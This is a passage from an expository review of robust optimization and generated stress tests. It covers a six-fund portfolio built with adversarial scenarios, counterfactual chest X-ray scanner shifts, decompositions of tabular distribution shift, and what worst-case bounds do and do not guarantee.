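A smaller $\gamma$ makes label changes less common, but no value rules them out, because some handwritten zeros are already close to eights. A safer approach is to show a random sample of the generated images to reviewers who don't know the original labels. The tester can then report the error rate on the images whose labels the reviewers confirm, and the share they reject. If they reject a large share, the ambiguity set is too wide for the labels, even if every image looks realistic.

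## A fund portfolio chosen with generated adverse scenarios

An investor with a fixed portfolio can calculate her loss for any day's returns, real or invented, so altered returns don't need the new labels that altered images may need. In their 2026 tutorial, Cheng, Zhu and Xie use this to extend the particle method from images to the choice of a portfolio from six exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange). The six cover large US companies, small US companies, developed markets abroad, emerging markets, bonds and gold.

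### From daily prices to a portfolio

The data are daily returns from 2023 to 2025. Cheng, Zhu and Xie train on the roughly 500 trading days up to the end of 2024 and hold back the rest for the final comparison. They subtract each fund's average return and divide the results by $s$, the average size of a daily return across all six funds.

A generative model then learns the nominal distribution by *flow matching*. Training draws a straight line from each recorded day to a point of random noise, and a neural network learns the line's direction at each point along it. To generate an artificial day, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the learned directions backwards in 100 steps. Cheng, Zhu and Xie generate as many artificial days as there are training days.

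For a portfolio with weights $w$ and a day with returns $r$, the loss is

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{4}\log\big(1 + e^{4u}\big), \qquad u = \frac{q - w^{\top} r}{s}.$$

Here $u$ is the shortfall below a target return $q$, measured in units of a typical daily move. The formula smooths a rule that counts the shortfall on days that miss the target and zero on days that reach it. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the investor cannot borrow or bet on falling prices.

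The *nominal portfolio* has the lowest average loss on the artificial days. For a robust portfolio, an adversary moves each artificial day $\hat{x}_i$ to a worse place $z_i$ while the portfolio adapts:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{z_1,\dots,z_N}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\ell(z_i, w) - \frac{1}{2\gamma}\,|z_i - \hat{x}_i|^2\Big].$$

Cheng, Zhu and Xie run 100,000 alternating steps for each of four values of $\gamma$: 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The search starts from equal weights.

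The plots show the generated returns of each fund and the growth of each portfolio's wealth over the held-out period. As $\gamma$ rises, the generated returns shift further towards losses. The portfolio for $\gamma = 0.1$ did best, both on the actual returns and in a simple stress test.

### What the adversary does to the funds

With this loss function, each artificial day settles at a place that satisfies

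$$z_i - \hat{x}_i = -\gamma\, g_i\, w,$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss on that day, a number between 0 and 1. Each fund therefore falls in proportion to its share of the portfolio. As in the ten-asset market, the distance ignores how much each fund usually moves.

The slope depends on the target, which is a daily return of 0.02, or 2 per cent. A mixed portfolio seldom gains that much in a day. Even if the typical daily move were 1 per cent, the slope would be above 0.98 on every day when the portfolio gained less than 1 per cent. The loss is then almost exactly the target minus the return, so risk hardly matters. For example, the average loss would be 2.000 over two flat days and 2.002 over a gain of 1 per cent followed by a fall of 1 per cent.

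With a slope of 1, the adversary makes the same move every day. The scenario is a market in which whatever the investor holds earns steadily less. It has no crash, and the funds move together just as they did before. The robust portfolio then minimises

$$\text{average shortfall} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j w_j^2.$$

The sum of squared weights measures concentration. It is 1 for a portfolio with everything in one fund and one sixth for equal weights across the six funds. A simpler case with two funds shows the effect of $\gamma$. Suppose the better fund's average daily return exceeds the other's by 0.05 typical moves, or about 7.5 per cent a year if the typical move is 0.6 per cent.

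| $\gamma$ | Share in the better fund | Daily fall the adversary imposes on it, in typical moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 0.075 |
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.525 |
| 10 | 50.3% | 5.0 |

At 0.01 the adversary does not change the chosen portfolio. At 10 it imposes losses that no market could sustain day after day, and the portfolio's weights, already nearly equal, only become more so. Only the middle of the range produces a compromise between return and diversification.

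*Wasserstein penalisation as an endogenous breadth constraint in penalised mean-variance portfolio selection* (Chen, 2026) shows that, under a penalty of this kind, the robust portfolio has the best unpenalised score among portfolios no more concentrated than itself. If one of those portfolios had a better score before the penalty, it would also have a better score after it, but the robust portfolio is the one with the best penalised score. An investor could therefore reach the same portfolio by capping concentration at the right level, without generating any adverse scenarios.

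Chen proves this for portfolios that trade average return against variance, but the argument carries over to the six funds to the extent that the loss is linear. It suggests that the portfolio with $\gamma = 0.1$ may have done well because it spread the money sensibly. The nominal portfolio is also easy to beat, since an investor who nearly ignores risk will tend to put everything into the fund with the highest average return. The portfolios' weights would settle whether this explains the result, but Cheng, Zhu and Xie plot only the portfolios' wealth. An equal-weight portfolio, which they use as a starting point, would have been a useful comparison.

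In Chen's data on mainland Chinese shares, the cap explained most of the benefit. An ordinary portfolio with a cap based on how concentrated the robust portfolio had been in earlier periods recovered about five sixths of the robust portfolio's advantage over equal weights. The remaining sixth came from the robust portfolio's ability to adjust its concentration to current data.

### One test period

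The ranking of the six-fund portfolios rests on a single split of the data, with about 250 days of testing, so a clear lead on a wealth chart can easily be luck. If two portfolios are equally good in the long run and the gap between their daily returns has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, chance alone produces a cumulative gap with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points over 250 days.

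The held-out period is also used both to select $\gamma = 0.1$ as the best value and to measure how well that value performs, which risks overstating its performance through the optimizer's curse. An investor could avoid this by choosing $\gamma$ on the last months of 2024, much as in the holdout method described earlier, and testing only the resulting portfolio on 2025.

Other work gives some idea of how much the period matters. Chen compared the same kind of robust portfolio with equal weights in two separate periods. It earned 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a day more in one and 0.04 to 0.05 points a day less in the next. (A lead of 0.3 points a day would double the investor's relative wealth within a year, so the sizes deserve suspicion, but the change of sign is a fair warning.)

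Repeated simulations are a better way to study the choice of radius, because the experimenter can draw as many test periods as needed. *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) averages its results over 500 runs, each with 1,000 fresh test samples. As in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's simulations, performance was better at small to moderate radii, and reliability was better at larger ones. It is therefore sensible to look for a good portfolio at a moderate $\gamma$. The support for a value of 0.1 is much weaker, and that value would mean something different with another loss or another scale for the returns.

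### A stress test that moves every portfolio equally

The second comparison lowers every fund's return by 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, on every held-out day. Because the weights sum to one,

$$\sum_j w_j\,(r_j - 0.001) = \sum_j w_j r_j - 0.001.$$

The stress lowers every portfolio's daily return by the same 0.1 percentage points. Over 250 days this cuts final wealth by about 22 per cent, which is severe, but it cuts every portfolio's wealth by almost the same proportion. A portfolio that finished 10 per cent ahead of another without the stress would finish about 10.01 per cent ahead with it, and the small difference comes from compounding.

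So the win for $\gamma = 0.1$ under stress repeats the first win and gives no further evidence of robustness. Cheng, Zhu and Xie call the test intentionally simple and don't offer it as a full model of market stress. An investor can use it to judge whether she could bear a poor year. It would separate the portfolios only if some funds lost more than others. For example, if the four share funds each lost 0.0015 a day and the other funds lost nothing, a portfolio with 80 per cent in shares would lose 0.0012 a day and one with 40 per cent would lose 0.0006.

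A more demanding test could have used the generated scenarios. It would hold the nominal portfolio fixed, let the adversary move the artificial days against it, and repeat this for each robust portfolio at the same $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$, after the penalty for movement, the straight-line formula adds 0.5 typical moves to the average loss of a portfolio with everything in one fund and 0.08 to that of an equally weighted one. The test would therefore distinguish the portfolios, but mostly by how concentrated they are.

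### Judging a generated scenario

Cheng, Zhu and Xie say a stress distribution should reveal failures that are adverse yet plausible. They propose judging it by the losses in the tail, the constraints the decision breaks under stress, how sensitive the decision is, and a comparison with standard adversaries such as Wasserstein DRO. They treat realistic-looking samples as secondary. Their own six-fund study doesn't meet this standard, because it uses final wealth in place of all these measures. A comparison with standard DRO would be feasible, since Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's convex program already handles ten assets.

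The criterion they consider most informative is *decision regret*, the extra loss from choosing a decision for the constructed distribution instead of the true one. If $\theta_Q$ is the best decision for the constructed distribution $Q$, and $P^*$ is the distribution that the decision actually meets, then

$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}_{P^*}\big[\ell(\theta_Q, Z)\big] - \min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{P^*}\big[\ell(\theta, Z)\big].$$

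In the toy example with three possible demand patterns, the shop's best order for the past data was 110 and its robust order was 112. Their regrets depend on what demand does next:

| Order | Demand unchanged | Demand up by 10 | Demand down by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 112 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 4 |

The robust order costs less if demand rises and more in the other two cases. Outside an invented example, nobody knows $P^*$, so Cheng, Zhu and Xie suggest estimating regret from held-out periods, common stress scenarios or controlled changes to the data. Regret is a good measure of whether a scenario helped someone choose, but not of whether a stress test exposed a real weakness.

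The quality of the nominal model matters too, because the adversary starts from the artificial days it generates. In the tutorial's other example, on power cuts in ten counties around Atlanta, Cheng, Zhu and Xie use 245,472 records. They compare generated and recorded outages in each county and check the correlations between counties. The fund example has about 500 records and no comparable check. It also lacks a portfolio based directly on the recorded returns, which would show what the generative model added. *Sampler-Robust Optimization under Generative Models* (2026) protects the decision against errors in the generator, and reports more stable portfolios and better results under distribution shift.

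Cheng, Zhu and Xie advise that recorded data, a standard fitted distribution or resampling can work as well as a generative model, and more transparently, when a problem has few dimensions or little data. They also prefer these methods when the decision depends mainly on averages, variances or quantiles. Generative models are most useful for complicated dependence, extreme events or many dimensions, provided there are plenty of training samples and the models lead to better decisions than a simpler method. The simpler methods seem better suited to this portfolio problem, which has six funds, two years of data and a loss that is almost an average.

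### Tests tied to the policy in use

In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) propose a larger role for generated scenarios. They consider AI systems that place orders, route vehicles or schedule hospital beds on their own, and argue that good average performance is not enough evidence to trust such a system. Before it receives more authority, a generator should search for conditions in which the *deployed policy*, the rule the system actually uses to make decisions, performs badly. A list of generic extremes would be inadequate. The uniform cut in fund returns is generic in this sense because it takes no account of what the investor holds.

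The search should stay within declared classes of stress, so that a failure is relevant and a pass has a stated scope. Dai and colleagues recommend six steps, which an investor in the six funds might apply as follows:

1. Define the loss and the limits that the system must never break, such as a fall of more than 15 per cent in a year.
2. List the plausible kinds of shift, for instance a fall in all shares, or in shares and bonds together.
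3. Choose a measure of distance between distributions.
4. Set the size of the shift from past periods of stress. The two training years are too short for this, so she would need data from earlier crises.
5. Decide how much ordinary performance to give up for protection.
6. Prepare a response, such as switching to a cautious portfolio, for when results in use turn out worse than the worst-case bound.

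The fourth step must be done separately for each class. Suppose a portfolio has 20 per cent in each of three share funds and 40 per cent in bonds. If the adversary may move the returns in one class by a total distance of 1 percentage point, the worst fall in the portfolio's return is 0.35 points when it moves the shares and 0.40 when it moves the bonds. The bonds look more dangerous only because their returns normally vary much less, so a 1-point move is far more extreme for them than for the shares.

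Dai and colleagues also recommend reporting nominal and robust results together, so that managers and regulators can see what the protection costs. For the shop, ordering 112 saves 1.2 when demand rises but gives up 0.4 when it doesn't. A manager needs both figures to decide whether the larger order is worthwhile, because it would look like the better choice in a report on rising demand alone and a mistake in one on past demand alone. The advice is sound and requires no generative model.

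The case for generated stress tests of deployed policies still rests mostly on argument. *Assured Autonomy* is a conceptual paper. Its most detailed example, a factory that supplies a distribution centre, includes equations for stock, shipments and unmet orders, and a worst-case limit on how often the centre may run out. Dai and colleagues don't solve them for any data, and they name computation at scale as an open challenge. They rely on FlowDRO and the image study by Cheng, Xie and colleagues for the claim that worst cases have become computable. Xie is an author of both, as well as of *Assured Autonomy* and the tutorial, so the four works don't independently support one another.

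They also disagree about using generative models when data are scarce. *Assured Autonomy* suggests that the generator then needs to represent the ambiguity set in a controlled way and that fidelity to the true process is secondary. The tutorial reserves generative models mainly for problems with abundant samples. The first position is defensible when a tester only wants to find out what a policy depends on, but a scenario from an inaccurate generator is weak evidence that the failure it shows could occur.

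A small experiment could apply the proposal to the six funds. The experimenter would freeze several portfolios at the end of 2024, specify the classes of stress and their limits, and generate each portfolio's worst case before looking at any later returns. There would be some reason to trust the scenarios if, over several periods, the generated losses predicted which portfolios lost the most in later bad weeks, and did so more reliably than a simple measure of concentration.

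## Chest X-ray classifiers: whether constructed shifts match real ones

A classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays may do worse when a hospital changes its X-ray machine, because images from different makes of machine look slightly different. A hospital with no labelled images from the new machine can construct some. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* does this and compares the classifiers' results on the constructed images with their results on real ones from the other machine. Few of the stress tests described so far include such a comparison.

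The tester names a change, such as a different scanner, and the method imitates it, whether the change harms or helps the classifier. Because the method doesn't search for a worst case, its results can't show that worst-case distributions are realistic, but they do show how someone could test whether they are.

### Giving an X-ray a different scanner

The researchers, a team at Imperial College London, used PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays. They compared images from two makes of scanner, Philips and IDC. Their generative model is a hierarchical variational autoencoder, which turns an X-ray into a code and back, like the autoencoders described earlier. It also receives the scanner type and the patient's recorded sex, so the code doesn't have to store them. Changing the scanner takes three steps:

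1. The model encodes an X-ray, given its actual scanner and the patient's recorded sex.
2. The tester keeps the code but replaces "Philips" with "IDC".
3. The model decodes the same code with the new scanner type.

The code should represent the patient's anatomy, so the new image should show the same chest as if the other machine had recorded it. The pneumonia label should therefore still be correct, though the researchers leave a check by radiologists to future work.

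All this assumes a simple causal diagram in which scanner and sex each affect the image but are not linked to each other. If one scanner had been used mainly in a ward for very sick patients, the model could learn signs of illness as part of that scanner's appearance and add them to images of healthy chests.

The generative model's training used images from both scanners but no pneumonia labels. The method therefore suits a hospital with many unlabelled images from the new machine, but it can't predict the effect of a machine that nobody has used yet.

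### The comparison with real images

The Imperial team trained each pneumonia classifier on images from one scanner and tested it on images from the other. They trained 18 classifiers, one for each combination of three network designs, three random starts and two training scanners. They measured average precision, which is high when the images a classifier ranks as most suspicious do show pneumonia.

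Average precision also depends on how common the disease is, and pneumonia appeared in about 6 per cent of one scanner's test images and 2 per cent of the other's. The researchers therefore selected real images from the second scanner with the same mix of age groups and pneumonia cases as the original test set. The remaining difference in performance should come mostly from the scanner.

They also ran five classical stress tests, which blur an image or change its brightness, contrast, sharpness or gamma (the balance of its mid-tones). Each edit had one fixed strength, which is hard to choose because a weak edit may do nothing and a strong one may damage the image in a way no scanner would.

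The table compares the changes in performance on constructed and real images. Rank agreement is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of results that both tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Shift | Direction correct, generated images | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple edit | Rank agreement, generated images | Rank agreement, best simple edit |
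|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, X-rays | 100% | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Recorded sex, X-rays | 83% | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | at most 0.36 |
| Scanner and sex together, X-rays | 100% | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Scanner, mammograms | 96% | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower |

In the scanner experiment, performance fell on Philips images and rose on IDC images. The generated images reproduced both changes, while the simple edits produced too small a fall and did not reproduce the rise. On Philips images, estimates of the change in average precision were off by 0.017 on average with the generated images, compared with at least 0.041 with any simple edit. On IDC images, blurring gave marginally closer estimates than the generated images did.

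The changes were smaller and less regular when the classifiers were trained on patients of one recorded sex and tested on the other. Tests on the generated images predicted the direction of the change correctly in 83 per cent of cases and had the smallest average errors of any method. The researchers warn that the model may also change features that are only correlated with recorded sex in these data, such as how staff took the image.

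The correlation of 0.95 comes from the third experiment, in which scanner and recorded sex changed together. The average errors in that experiment ranged from 0.003 to 0.032, and in all four combinations the average error was lower than that of any simple edit.

The mammography experiment trained nine classifiers to grade breast density on images from one scanner and tested them on images from three others. The generated images usually predicted the direction of the change in performance correctly but underestimated the loss, most of all for the Senograph 2000D. For that scanner, the average error of the prediction was 0.031, barely better than the 0.033 from changing the gamma. For the Lorad Selenia, all five simple edits predicted performance more accurately than the generated images did.

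### Predicting the shift and ranking the classifiers

A hospital choosing a classifier for a new scanner needs to know which one will perform best on its images. The correlation of 0.93 is weak evidence for that choice because it pools nine classifiers applied to Philips images with nine applied to IDC images.

Suppose all nine classifiers in the first group got worse and all nine in the second got better, as the overall results suggest. A test that gets these directions right puts 81 of the 153 possible pairs in the correct order. If it ordered the classifiers within each group at random, its rank agreement would be about 0.53, slightly above the observed 0.49. The generated images therefore showed which move would reduce performance, but they may have given no information about which classifier would handle it best.

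The results for recorded sex are more encouraging. The same calculation gives at most 0.53, and the observed agreement was 0.70, so the test probably did better than chance among classifiers facing the same shift. With both changes together, random ordering within the four groups would give up to 0.77, not far below the observed 0.83. The correlations are rightly reported without significance tests, because the samples are small and the classifiers are related. Pneumonia cases were also scarce, with only 54 in one of the combined comparisons.

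The weak results for the simple edits fit a broader pattern. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests ten algorithms that predict a classifier's performance on new data, using 29 data sets and 1,444 trained models. The algorithms work on images with synthetic corruptions, which earlier studies mostly relied on, but perform poorly under diverse natural shifts. A method that works on artificially blurred images may therefore still fail on images from a different hospital.

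A validation of a worst-case distribution could copy much of the X-ray study, including the matched real data and the simpler alternatives for comparison, but it would need different measures of success. It would be more useful to check whether the real loss stays below the worst-case value, and whether the models with the highest worst-case losses also do worst after a real shift. Correctly predicting a fall in performance shows little, because a worst-case search always predicts harm. It would have been wrong about the IDC images, where performance improved. Overestimating the loss isn't an error, since the real shift may be milder than the worst one in the set.

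### Which changes occur in tabular data

A worst-case test also needs an ambiguity set that contains the kind of change that happens in practice. The mix of inputs can change, and so can the relation between inputs and outcome, in which case people with the same recorded features have different outcomes in the new place than in the old one.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) explains why image and tabular data tend to shift in different ways. People label a given image in much the same way everywhere, so shifts in image data are mostly changes in the inputs. Tables often omit a variable that affects the outcome, and when that variable changes, the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome appears to change.

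*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a loss in performance between the two causes. The relation can only be compared for inputs that occur in both places, so the method uses a *shared distribution* $S$ over those inputs. Let $\mu_P(x)$ be the model's average loss for people with inputs $x$ in the old place $P$, and $\mu_Q(x)$ the same in the new place $Q$. Then

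$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\mu_P]}_{\text{more hard cases}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_Q-\mu_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar cases}}.$$

Suppose the old place is 80 per cent young and 20 per cent middle-aged, while the new place is half middle-aged and half elderly. In the old place, the model's error rate is 10 per cent for the young and 20 per cent for the middle-aged. In the new place, it is 30 per cent for the middle-aged and 40 per cent for the elderly. The overall error rate therefore rises from 12 to 35 per cent. Only the middle-aged appear in both places, so $S$ consists of them. Of the 23-point rise, 8 points come from more hard cases, 10 from a changed relation and 5 from unfamiliar cases.

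With many variables, nobody can list the shared inputs by hand, so the method trains a classifier to predict which of the two places a person's inputs came from. It then gives more weight to people whose place the classifier can't predict confidently.

The three parts need different remedies. Reweighting the old data can help when cases that were always hard become more common. Unfamiliar cases require collecting and labeling new examples. If the relation between the inputs and the outcome has changed, the model needs fresh data from the new place or better variables. For example, a model that predicted income did worse in Puerto Rico than in California, partly because its data did not include language. Adding language features to the California data improved its performance in Puerto Rico.

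Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, asked which kind of change predominates in real tabular data. They trained models in one place or period, tested them in another, and divided the loss in performance between changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Their co-author Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, reports that a change in that relation was the main cause in 80 per cent of the 169 pairs with a significant fall in performance. The pairs are not a random sample of the world's data, and many come from the US census, but the result contrasts with the usual focus on changes in the inputs.

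*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the expanded August 2025 revision of the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), covers eight data sets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 method configurations. A changed relation is still the most common kind of shift, and robust training methods, including DRO, do no better than ordinary ones. Model type and the way settings were chosen affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did.

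These findings expose a gap in the worst-subpopulation test. When Li and colleagues select warfarin patients by all the recorded features but not by dose, the relation between features and dose stays the same in every subpopulation. The worst-case value therefore does not account for an unrecorded difference, such as diet, that changes the dose similar patients need. Selecting by dose as well would let the relation change, but the change might not resemble a real shift.

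### Worst-case distributions and real states

A chart in Namkoong's talk compares the accuracy of logistic regression models trained on each US state's data with accuracy on a worst-case distribution from a DRO model trained on California. Accuracy is low even for California, and Namkoong concludes that the worst-case distribution doesn't match the real states.

He also trained two kinds of tree-based models on the worst-case distribution from DRO with relative entropy. This should have prepared the models well if that distribution resembled the data in the places where they would be used. In a task about public health insurance, the result for the worst of 50 states improved, but accuracy across the states fell a great deal.

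The exponential weights described earlier can explain such a fall. Suppose 100 people have identical recorded features and 20 of them have public insurance. The model predicts that none of them has it, so it is wrong about those 20. If the worst-case distribution gives each error nine times the weight of a correct prediction, the 20 count as 180 people while the other 80 still count as 80, and 69 per cent of the group appears to have public insurance. A new model trained on this distribution would predict public insurance for everyone in the group and be right about only 20 of the 100 real people.

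A relative-entropy adversary increases the weight of errors wherever they occur, but changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes can be much more selective. When an income model moved from California to Puerto Rico, that relation changed most in occupations that depend on language.

This is evidence against using such a worst case as a forecast. The worst-case value can still be a valid upper bound, even if the distribution behind it is harsher than every real state. The comparison covers census data and its training trial uses relative entropy, so it doesn't show whether a Wasserstein or parametric worst case would match real shifts more closely.

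No published study appears to have carried out the complete test, which is to freeze a model, compute its worst-case distribution and compare that distribution with real shifts at many later sites. Li and colleagues used satellite images to test whether the worst-case loss identifies the better model, and the sepsis study compared estimated and actual accuracy at one other hospital. Both results were favourable, but neither study checked whether the worst-case distribution had occurred.

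Namkoong proposes basing the ambiguity set on observed shifts rather than choosing it for mathematical convenience. In one trial, a model trained on people under 25 had to predict income for older age groups, and the adversary could alter only the variables that differed most between ages. In another, where the shift was from Nebraska to Louisiana, the adversary could change how selected variables related to insurance. Performance varied greatly with the variables chosen, so the choice remains delicate even when data on past shifts guide it.

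### Tracing a real loss to a group or a fault

Once performance has fallen, the tester can study the actual shift instead of guessing at one. SHIFT, the method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, first tests whether any sufficiently large group has suffered more than a tolerable loss. It runs separate tests for changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Like Li and colleagues' test, each finds a candidate group on one part of the data and checks it on another. If either test finds a harmed group, a second stage searches for a few variables that could explain the loss.

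One trial tested a model for predicting public health insurance, trained on data from Nebraska, on data from Louisiana. Its accuracy fell by 13.7 per cent on average, but by 19.4 per cent in a group that made up half the Louisiana data. Demographic variables could account for the losses. Updating only those variables, and only for that group, raised the AUC in Louisiana from 69.2 to 74.8 per cent. Retraining for everyone raised it to 73.0 per cent, though the confidence intervals overlap.

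In the other trial, a model that predicts unplanned readmissions moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 per cent overall and by 15.4 per cent in one group. SHIFT flagged the recorded number of emergency visits, and the researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any group.

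A stress test that made emergency visits more common would have missed this problem, because the patients' real visits were not the cause. SHIFT, however, may not narrow the problem to one variable when the data set is small, because it keeps each variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out. In one simulation with 8,000 records from each place, it detected a harmful change in the relation only 56 per cent of the time.

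Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish changes in people from faults in the data before the new outcomes are known. In their main example, a model predicts which subscribers to a music service will not renew. If recorded listening drops for many users, they may be losing interest, and more of them will leave. Or the software may have failed to match users to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case the users are as likely to renew as before.

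They tried two existing ways to estimate the model's current performance. One reweights old, labelled users to match the new records. The other, optimal transport, treats the new records as altered versions of the old ones and carries the old labels over. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which balances missed departures against false alarms.

| What really happened | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
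|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only for the change it assumes, and when both changes occurred, both methods did worse than assuming no change. Worst-case tests have the same problem because they also build scenarios by reweighting or moving data points, and the new records alone aren't enough to determine which is appropriate.

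Leest and colleagues use the software's logs to reproduce the fault in old labelled records. If the logs show that matching failed for half the users, they blank out the same share of those records. They then reweight the records to represent the current users, using variables the fault didn't affect. With missing data in the subscriber example, the average error in estimated F1 was 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for reweighting alone and 11.2 for no adjustment. But for loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave the best estimate of F1.

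The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help. In a twelve-week illustration, failures to match user profiles affected many records in week 6, but fixing them would have helped little. A faulty translation of payment methods mattered more. By week 12, replacing out-of-date listening records would have lowered F1. So the size of a data fault, like the size of a shift, is a poor guide to the damage it does.

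These faults were simulated, and the main experiments assumed that the logs had identified them. The procedure also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled. That fall was in the real data without any added fault, and its cause is unknown. Reproducing every known fault doesn't help with a change that neither the logs nor the recorded variables capture.

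### A bound is not a forecast

A worst-case test avoids some of this guesswork by covering many possible changes at once, but the result has a narrower meaning. If $Q^*$ is the distribution the model will actually meet, the worst-case value guarantees only that

$$Q^* \in B_\varepsilon(P) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[\ell] \;\le\; \max_{Q\,\in\, B_\varepsilon(P)}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell].$$

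For the shop's order of 100 and a Wasserstein radius of 4, the worst-case bound on the average cost is 36. A rise in demand of 4 units every day is within the set and brings the average cost to 29.6. Shifts outside the set can exceed the bound, but not all do. A rise of 10 units brings the average cost to 38, while a fall of 10 units brings it to only 18.

Estimation error complicates the condition on the left. The shop measures distance from its five recorded days, which differ by chance from its true past demand. If $P_0$ is the true past distribution, the Wasserstein distance satisfies

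$$W(P, Q^*) \;\le\; W(P, P_0) + W(P_0, Q^*).$$

If the records lie 3 units from the true past demand and demand then shifts by 4, the radius must be at least 7 to be certain of including the new demand. Some tests estimate the worst-case value with a second model, and that estimate can also be too low. The bound applies to the long-run average, so the shop can have an unlucky week that costs more than 36 a day even if demand stays within the set.

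The worst-case value gives no probability of failure. Two shops with the same records, order and radius have the same bound, even if one has a rival about to close and the other has had the same customers for years. To calculate expected losses or decide how much insurance to buy, a manager also needs to know how likely the shifts are.

Past shifts can put an upper limit on the probability that the average cost exceeds the bound. Suppose the shop has measured 20 earlier changes in demand from one season to the next, and the next change is no more likely to be the largest of the 21 than any other. If the shop sets its radius to the largest past change, the next change has at most a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding it. Leaving sampling error aside, the average cost then has at most the same chance of exceeding the bound. The chance may be much lower, since most changes of a given size raise the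 cost less than the worst one does.

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) develop a related method for predictions, which gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95 per cent. This holds almost exactly for any new distribution within a fixed f-divergence of the training data, where f-divergences are a family of measures that includes relative entropy. They use data to estimate the likely size of future shifts, and they tested the method on newly collected versions of two standard image collections.

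Such estimates work only if the future shift is comparable to the variation in the data. They are little help with a first change of laboratory machine or a merger of two hospitals, because there may be no earlier case to measure.
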